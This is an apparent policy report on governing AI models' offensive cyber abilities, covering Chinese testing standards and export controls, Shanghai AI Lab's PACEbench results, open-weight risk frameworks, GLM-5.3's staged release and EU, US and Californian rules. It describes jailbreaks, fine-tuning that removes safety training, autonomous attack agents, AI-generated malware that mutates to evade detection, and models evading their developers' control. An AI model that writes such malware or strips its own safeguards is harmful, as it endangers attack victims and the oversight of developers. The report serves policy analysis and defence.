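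In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, said that the approach to checking systems combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li said that testing should continue throughout a system's life, with content and scenarios that change as the technology does. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

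The outside checks would matter most for malware. Under TC260-003, a provider writes its own test questions and may grade the answers itself, so a provider that never asks about malware has no malware results to report. A third party could bring its own questions, but one that checks only whether the provider followed the standard would accept a question bank that leaves malware out.

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI, saying that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Malware is not listed as a separate dimension.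 The testers are to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied or malformed inputs to find faults. The problems they want to curb include jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get a model past its safety rules.

None of the six dimensions is offensive cyber capability. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the annex to TC260-003. The match could be a coincidence, but if the ministry's centre has adopted that list, malware again has no category. Testers could still use requests for malware when they try out jailbreaks, but that would test only the model's safeguards, not its ability to write malware.

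### The draft ban on exporting malware technology

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. It is the strictest Chinese measure on AI-made malware so far, although it remains a draft. In recent years the catalogue had mostly covered processing and manufacturing technologies for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The draft adds 23 AI technologies, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

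The ban would include AI-driven "恶意代码生成与变异技术", technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutation means changing code to avoid detection, as the malware that called Gemini did. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, the entry covers technology for generating malicious code, adaptively evading defences and automatically producing variants that avoid detection. The technology must meet specified thresholds and be capable of attacking critical information infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems.

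The condition about targets could be read in two ways. Akin refers to technology "capable of attacking" such systems. That reading would be very broad, because ministries and power companies use many of the same operating systems as everyone else, and malware that works on an ordinary office network may work on theirs. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a technology is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive setting. On that reading, a general malware generator could escape the ban because its maker never designed it for government targets. The final wording will have to settle which reading applies, and that choice probably matters more than any numerical threshold.

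The commerce ministry explained its reasons in a statement reproduced in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). It said such technology could be used to attack sensitive systems or get around national defences, and could endanger both national security and the common security of humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The ministry also said it wanted to keep AI under human control. This wording is close to the framework's, but the catalogue will add a legal prohibition once it takes effect.

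AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require a licence instead of falling under the ban. Jincheng Tongda & Neal link this to its use in both defence and attack. The distinction makes sense because defenders have less use for tools that disguise malicious code. However, security companies generate malware variants to test their own products, and a complete ban could make it harder for a Chinese company to share such a tool with a foreign partner.

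General-purpose models fall mainly under other entries. Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three conditions. ChinaTalk lists these as at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of capability, meaning a top-ten world ranking in public evaluations. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed two trillion parameters.

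These conditions measure size and general standing. A smaller model tuned to write malware could meet none of them, and would then be controlled only if it met the terms of the malicious-code entry. A general model can also write malicious code without having been built for it, and the ministry does not specify in its statement when such a model becomes malicious-code technology. The ministry does say that the great majority of AI technologies could still leave China freely, so it presumably does not intend to treat every capable coding model as a weapon.

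### Exemptions for open and online models

The controls would exempt AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to ITHome's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). This exemption would cover the DeepSeek weights that anyone can already download. It would apparently also cover ARTEX, the open-source attack framework that Vapor Panda used, even if ARTEX met the criteria for the ban.

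The ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, which it summed up as "即报即出", roughly "export as soon as you report". This must apply only to restricted technologies, since nobody can get a licence for a prohibited one. So a company probably could not publish a new malware generator that met the criteria, but it might be able to publish a powerful new tool for finding vulnerabilities with little delay.

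The ministry also does not treat online access as an export of a model's technology, so a Chinese company can let foreign customers use a restricted large model through an app, a website or a programming interface without this counting as an export. According to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing the model on a customer's own computers abroad would count as an export, although a company that installed it in its own overseas cloud could get easier treatment.

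This is a normal way to draw the line in export law, but it leaves much of the misuse described so far outside the controls. An attacker in another country can send requests to a model in China and receive malicious code without the technology that produced it leaving China. ITHome also reproduces the ministry's general assurance that products made with listed technologies are not controlled. The ministry was speaking about all 40 technologies, including those for solar cells, and it is unclear whether it would count finished malware as such a product.

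The draft export rule would limit who abroad can obtain malicious-code technology, but it would not restrict use inside China. A Chinese company could still develop the technology for a domestic customer, including a state agency, subject to other laws.

### The duty to register, and the state of the draft

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Exporters must now register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license its use abroad (including licences for model weights), or hand its ownership or control to a foreign party. The ministry can add further cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

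Registration gives the ministry a record of what companies are sending abroad, but it is not an approval process. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. The form covers the recipient, the end use and any export made without a contract. This last item may be aimed at open-source releases and code that companies share within a corporate group.

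The government has declared malicious-code technology too dangerous to export, but until the new catalogue takes effect, the announcement itself requires only that an exporter register it. Other laws and the existing catalogue still apply. The registration requirement may also deter companies, because they would have to tell the ministry in writing about the export.

The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as in force. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the range of activities that exporters must register remained unsettled.

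### Moonshot's cut to its own model

About a week after the announcement, the Beijing company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November and said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

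The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports results from Moonshot's own benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without the reductions in hacking ability scored 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro therefore failed about twice as often, but it still succeeded on four out of five tasks and did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the benchmark covers only part of the attack chain.

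Moonshot filtered cyber data out of its training data, as TC260 had asked developers in 2024 to do with data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. For an open-weight model, filtering has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because removing the refusals does not restore the missing knowledge. A user could still train the model further on cyber data, and the model's score remained high after filtering, which suggests that much of the ability comes from general programming skill.

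The timing of the cut to the model's cyber skills suggests a connection with the export draft, but there is no proof of one. The model is in the three-trillion-parameter class, so it would exceed the draft's threshold for large models and stay on the list regardless of its hacking ability. ChinaTalk noted that companies have a different incentive, to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because the rule doesn't cover technology that is already public. Moonshot also defended open release, arguing that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. No Chinese rule in force required the cut, and none bars companies from publishing the weights of models that score above a set level.

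## Red lines and tests set by Chinese laboratories

Moonshot had to decide for itself how much hacking skill to leave in an open-weight model, because no Chinese rule sets a limit. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have proposed a way for developers to make such decisions. They published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework has six stages, from identifying a model's risks to setting up the committees and review boards that oversee the process.

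### Lines and zones

A red line in this framework is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that comes before it. Cyber offence has separate lines from biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already set out the yellow line as a way to decide where to spend effort. Models below it would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safety measures.

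A red line describes harm in the world, so no test of a model can show directly that the model has crossed one. Testers look for yellow lines instead. The July 2025 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could lead to the unacceptable outcome, each built from three elements. The deployment environment is where the model runs and who supervises it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless employee or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill that makes the scenario possible.

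A model that can write working exploits may pose little danger on a security company's own server, with a few trusted users and full logs. The same model becomes more dangerous if the company sells access to anyone with a credit card. An approach that focuses on the specific dangerous skill suits malware better than TC260's grading does.

The analysis puts a model in one of three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely but has to keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For these, version 2.0 relies on customer identity checks, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and supervision of where people use it. The developer of a red-zone model has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

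### The first verdict

In July 2025 the laboratory concluded that none of the 18 models it had tested crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. It rated both kinds of cyber test, capture-the-flag puzzles and autonomous attacks, at two on a six-step scale. It rated persuasion, where most models were in the yellow zone, at three. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence were gradually falling among newly released models.

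Each task was limited to one run and 30 messages, so this verdict is weaker evidence than it may appear. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory wrote that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and the same caution would have been reasonable for cyber offence.

### How PACEbench works

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab released version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with newer models and harder cyber tests. The report still uses capture-the-flag puzzles to estimate uplift. Models quickly solved the easy and medium puzzles but failed when they had to plan far ahead or work out what a complicated compiled program did. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

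For autonomous attacks, the laboratory used PACEbench, a set of 32 test environments, 17 of which were new. Its designers wanted to avoid what they call a "presumption of guilt". In an ordinary puzzle the target always has a flaw, and a model can rely on that. A real attacker doesn't know whether a machine has a flaw and may spend hours on one that has none.

Every PACEbench task uses real flaws that already have an entry in the public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The tasks come in four groups:

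- A: 17 tasks with one flaw on one machine, all involving web applications
- B: seven tasks with several machines, of which one, some or all have a flaw
- C: five tasks in which the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next
- D: three tasks in which a current web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, protects the flawed application

Difficulty also varies within the groups. For each flaw in group A, the designers looked up how many human users of iChunqiu, a Chinese online platform for security exercises, had solved the same problem.

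The agent works in the loop described earlier, with a command line, scanning tools and the ability to write and run its own code. It can take up to 80 steps on a task in group A and 150 on the others. It gets five attempts at each task and passes if at least one succeeds, so a model with a one-in-five chance on each attempt would pass about two-thirds of the time. This is a fair way to measure an attacker who can easily retry, but it exaggerates how dependable the model is.

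These limits are looser than those in the July 2025 edition, so the two editions' scores are not directly comparable. They are still tight compared with real attacks. At the pace of Vapor Panda's ARTEX agents, 150 steps of one command each would take about six minutes.

The total score runs from 0 to 1. Groups B and C each count for 30 per cent of it, and groups A and D for 20 per cent each:

total = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

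Each letter stands for the model's average result in that group. A model that solved all 17 single-machine tasks and nothing else would score only 0.2.

### What the models managed

The laboratory published PACEbench scores for ten models, all available before the end of January 2026.

| Model | A: one machine | B: several machines | C: chain | D: firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
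| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
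| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving ten of the 17 single-machine tasks. Success depended on the type of flaw. Models did fairly well at SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, but nearly all failed on one well-known flaw that lets an attacker read files outside a permitted folder. Detailed guidance usually helped, but in some cases a model succeeded with brief guidance after failing with a detailed write-up, which suggests that human instructions can lead a model away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

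Agents scored lower when the network included harmless machines alongside the flawed ones. They scanned the network inefficiently, misjudged which services had a flaw and got stuck on machines that had none. This supports the designers' complaint about ordinary puzzles and fits the failure of the DeepSeek-based agent that Unit 42 studied.

No model completed the hardest task in group C, which required the agent to use three flaws to cross two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro broke into the first machine but could not move to the next, often because they failed to use information they had found there or strayed from the goal.

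The laboratory concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, consistently pose a higher risk. All four models that it classes as reasoning models scored above the other six. But the lowest of the four, ByteDance's Doubao, scored only 0.004 higher than GLM-4.7, so the table is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Errors in the published results

The laboratory writes that no model succeeded in any of the three group D tasks, which are behind a firewall, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each completed one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's short summary, contains the same contradiction. In a caption there, the laboratory also writes that only models with reasoning capabilities succeeded, but it lists MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model.

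If the text is right, the three totals are about 0.067 too high, which is more than two-fifths of MiniMax's score, though the order of the ten models would stay the same. The error matters more for the claim about defences, because an agent that gets past a current firewall even once in three tasks is a different kind of threat from one that never does, and a reader can't tell which the laboratory observed.

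The scores in groups B and C don't fit the stated method either. If each of the five tasks in group C counts as a pass or a fail, the average can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the table gives 0.067 and 0.133. Some tasks probably received partial credit, since a chart in the report marks some as partly complete. In that case, a positive score in group C doesn't mean a model completed a chain.

The overview table in the July 2025 report had a column assigning a risk zone to each test, but the February version of the table does not. According to the short summary, the models had "limited autonomous offensive capability" but could still be powerful tools for human attackers.

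That conclusion quickly became outdated. By September 2026, TC260 was citing tests in which advanced models had completed simulated multi-step attacks. PACEbench may still be useful for comparing models, but its results from January 2026 are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

The February report also tests a defence, which the laboratory calls RvB, for red team versus blue team. One agent attacks a system and reports how it got in. A second agent uses the report to find and repair the flaw, and the first then attacks again. A repair counts only if the attack fails and the website still works, since an agent could stop any attack by breaking the website. After several rounds, the defending agent succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The exercise fits one of the arguments for letting models learn these skills, but the defending agent had the source code and a detailed report of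 each break-in, which real defenders often lack.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI tracks models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It scores each model's capabilities and how well its safeguards hold, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A very capable model can therefore have a low risk index if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest cyber offence index for any model rose by 31 per cent in a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout, while those of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families peaked early and then declined. A falling index can be reassuring for a model that people use through its developer's website, because the developer controls the safeguards. It is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, whose capability score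 better indicates what an attacker would have.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, headlined its report on the first quarter of 2026 with improving safeguards against misuse. In August, after the company launched version 2.0 of the platform, another headline reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices cover biology, chemistry and loss of control as well as cyber offence, so the headline alone doesn't show how much of the rise concerns hacking. Some of the rise may also be due to the change of version.

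### Why thresholds should be lower for open weights

The yellow-zone controls in version 2.0 don't work for an open-weight model, because once people can download the weights, the developer can't check who uses the model, filter their requests or withdraw it. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, published a companion document to deal with this, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but argues that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability.

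Their argument follows from the three elements of the original framework. The deployment environment becomes unpredictable because anyone can run the model anywhere, unsupervised. The range of threat sources also widens. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Only the better-equipped groups can retrain the largest models, but once one of them removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it.

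Developers of open-weight models also need to measure the third element, capability, differently. A company that sells access to a closed model can assess it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues want the developer of an open-weight model to assess the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through further training.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth element, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. In their scheme, a threshold is crossed when the other three elements together exceed this resilience. Open weights can improve resilience, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own computers. But a developer releases weights to every society at once. A well-run bank may be ready for a model when a small hospital with outdated software is not, and Tse and colleagues do not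 settle whose resilience should count.

They recommend an overall judgement instead of separate tests for each element, which is understandable because nobody has a good numerical measure of resilience. This approach also leaves a great deal of freedom to the developer, who usually wants to release the model.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own safeguards before release. A standard test, in which the tester types requests and reads the answers, gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, because the model may stop refusing after a small amount of further training. They therefore say developers must test what the model can do when retrained for misuse before releasing its weights, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights.

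Studies have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hid it, and in one study as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, but a user can still supply the missing information, for instance in a document. Filtering also left Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability.

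OpenAI ran an early test of this kind in 2025 on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how they trained versions of the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse on cyber tasks than o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" risk level. The study helped to establish the method, but its result applies to a model from August 2025 and doesn't show that the open-weight models of late 2026 are safe.

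### What a release adds

Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, and to base their precautions on its marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them should get standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them would need only lighter checks. Tse and colleagues concede that most current evaluations don't make these comparisons systematically.

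Comparing a model's capability with that of the best closed models is an imperfect way to measure the risk it adds. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, so an open-weight model that matched one of those could give criminals a capability they could not easily get otherwise. It would still fall only into the middle tier.

Comparing each new model with the last open release can also let total risk grow gradually, because each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk if its model is only slightly better. Tse and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but they don't specify how large a rise would be enough to stop a release.

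In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that estimate holds, a new hacking skill in a closed model would appear about half a year later in open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Defenders with access to the closed models could use them during that time to find and repair flaws. The institute published its estimate a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

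### The staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Two months later, Moonshot instead removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

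GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), Z.ai attributed the improvement to post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. If Z.ai could raise a model's hacking ability this way, another well-resourced team might be able to do the same with downloaded weights. This is a good reason to test what a model could do after more training, as well as what it can do at release. Tse and colleagues accordingly ask developers to test again after any material change in post-training.

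Z.ai released the model in stages. Vetted security partners tried it first in controlled settings. Broader access followed, including through a programming interface, and Z.ai published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. During the staged period, the company limited sensitive exploit features to its vetted partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but allow legitimate security testing. It also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

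The two-week delay gave partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still fix them. But two weeks is a very short head start for defenders, as the slow patching before NotPetya showed. Once the weights were public, users could also try to remove Z.ai's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary safeguards with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and observes that the release lent credibility to both sides of the open-weights debate. Supporters could point to the flaws the model had found, and opponents could point out that Z.ai itself had thought the model risky enough to delay.

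Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The security company Irregular has also tested the model, but the benchmark claim is Z.ai's own. If it is correct, GLM-5.3 was ahead of at least one leading closed model on one cyber skill. Under the framework that Z.ai later helped to write, a release that exceeds the most capable closed models calls for an outside audit. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice. They recommend staging for yellow-zone models but do not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone.

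### Who has to follow the frameworks

Neither framework is legally binding. Shanghai AI Lab can place another company's model in the red zone but can't make that company suspend work. Tse and colleagues present their document as recommendations, and they consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The government's draft export catalogue wouldn't restrict new open releases either, since they would receive licences automatically.

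Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that GLM-5.3 was, to the best of his knowledge, the first case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying open weights. That would be some evidence that voluntary norms can change what companies do. But Wagner's employer wrote the framework with Z.ai. They also published it after the delay began, so the document can't have caused the delay, though the ideas behind it may have contributed.

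The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades AI companies on safety. In December 2025, its reviewers credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but they found that companies' voluntary disclosures still fell short, that many tests had weak validity and that outside reviews were far from independent. An independent reviewer might, for example, have caught the contradictions in the PACEbench results.

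The frameworks could still influence binding rules. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, among other bodies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for China to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Countries would first have to agree on what a test should measure and what score should cause concern.

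## Thresholds and testing duties in Europe, the United States and Britain

The European Union, the United States and Britain have not agreed on thresholds or testing duties. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities, including hacking. California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, while Britain relies on companies to cooperate with a government institute. None of these governments has set a test score at which a developer must hold a model back. Developers choose that point themselves, so much of what happens after a bad result depends on their own policies.

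### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the most advanced general-purpose models because their abilities could lead to large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export list. The drafters of the detailed rules assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

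CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for these companies: they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains them in detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and has to prove compliance another way.

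According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the Code lists cyber offence among a few risks that need particular attention. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by making such attacks much easier for newcomers or by greatly increasing the damage attackers can do. The chapter's examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing.

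This definition covers both AI systems that help people carry out attacks and those that attack autonomously. A model that helped a small group assemble malware like NotPetya from published exploits could fall within it.

Companies that sign the Code run lighter tests during development, at points they fix in advance, and a full assessment before release. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Testers must use tools and methods comparable to a capable attacker's. A limit of 30 messages per task, like Shanghai AI Lab's in 2025, would be hard to defend under that standard.

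The Code also calls for companies to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. A company can skip the outside evaluators if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter for hacking tests, because few organisations have both the skill and the secure computers to run them. The company also chooses the evaluators, which gives it some influence over how thoroughly they test.

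A signatory to the Code must define in advance the levels of ability that would make a risk unacceptable. If a model reaches such a level and the safeguards are too weak, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It may have to delay the release, restrict access or withdraw a model already on sale. The company sets these levels itself and makes the first judgement about whether a model has reached them.

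Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to challenge that judgement. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a model the company has wrongly assessed could reach the public before an official notices the error.

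Incident reports might reveal some errors. According to BCLP, the reporting deadline is two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines help only if the developer learns that its model was involved, and cases like VoidLink suggest that it may not.

CSET judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". That seems right for outside evaluation and the duty to report. However, a small model built to write malware could stay below the computing threshold, a weakness the chapter shares with China's draft export list.

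### American federal policy

The United States briefly had a federal definition close to the European one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described "dual-use foundation models" that could pose a serious risk to security. One example was a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. TC260 used very similar words about cyber weapons in 2024. The order's definition depended on what a model could do, so a model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards such as refusals.

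The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government how they tested for such dangers and what they found. It did not require them to stop work if the results were bad. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The order also led to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers usually called AI 800-1. The second draft appeared in the same month as the revocation. It addresses the uplift problem directly because it deals with people who use a model to cause harm, and it has appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. NIST said that more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. The second draft added an overview of existing ways to evaluate models. Developers do not have to follow the guide, whose contents NIST described in its announcement as "voluntary best practices".

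The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of NIST and tests American companies' models by agreement. The government also asked it to assess foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The widest gap in ability was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak with openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, and the American models complied with 8 per cent.

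CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because they are open-weight. Their open weights also make the result on ability more important than the one on refusals, but the ability result is now old and predates GLM-5.3. CAISI works for a government that regards China as its main rival in AI. This is a reason to want other testers to repeat the comparison, but it is not evidence that the figures are wrong.

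### California and New York

In the United States, the states impose the strongest duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. According to the official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, the developer must also implement the framework.

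*California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several things, such as "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The cyber clause instead covers a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that amounts to a cyberattack.

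So the law treats help with a nerve agent as a catastrophic risk, but not help with a cyber weapon. If a model wrote most of the code for another NotPetya and a person released it, the damage might well exceed $1 billion, but the cyber clause would not apply because the model would only have assisted, and the clause does not mention assistance. VoidLink would fall outside the clause for the same reason. Vapor Panda's campaign is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the operator's occasional instructions to the agents were "meaningful" supervision. An attack might fall within the clause if a person started an agent and then left it alone.

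The California State Assembly's summary of the bill shows the same contrast between the two clauses. It also lists a third clause, which covers a model evading the control of its developer or user. Both that clause and the cyber clause fit incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, if the damage is large enough. Another provision excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Even if the cyber clause covered assistance, this provision could exclude much of that assistance, because much malware and exploit code is already public.

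A company's own framework may partly fill the gap. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. If a framework contains a threshold for help to human attackers, the company may have to follow it. But the company could omit such a threshold, and the law does not require it to withhold a model that reaches one.

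The law does not require outside testing either. A large developer must disclose whether it used third parties, but it can comply by truthfully saying that it did not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects to this reliance on disclosure. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a policy report written for California, which had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient".

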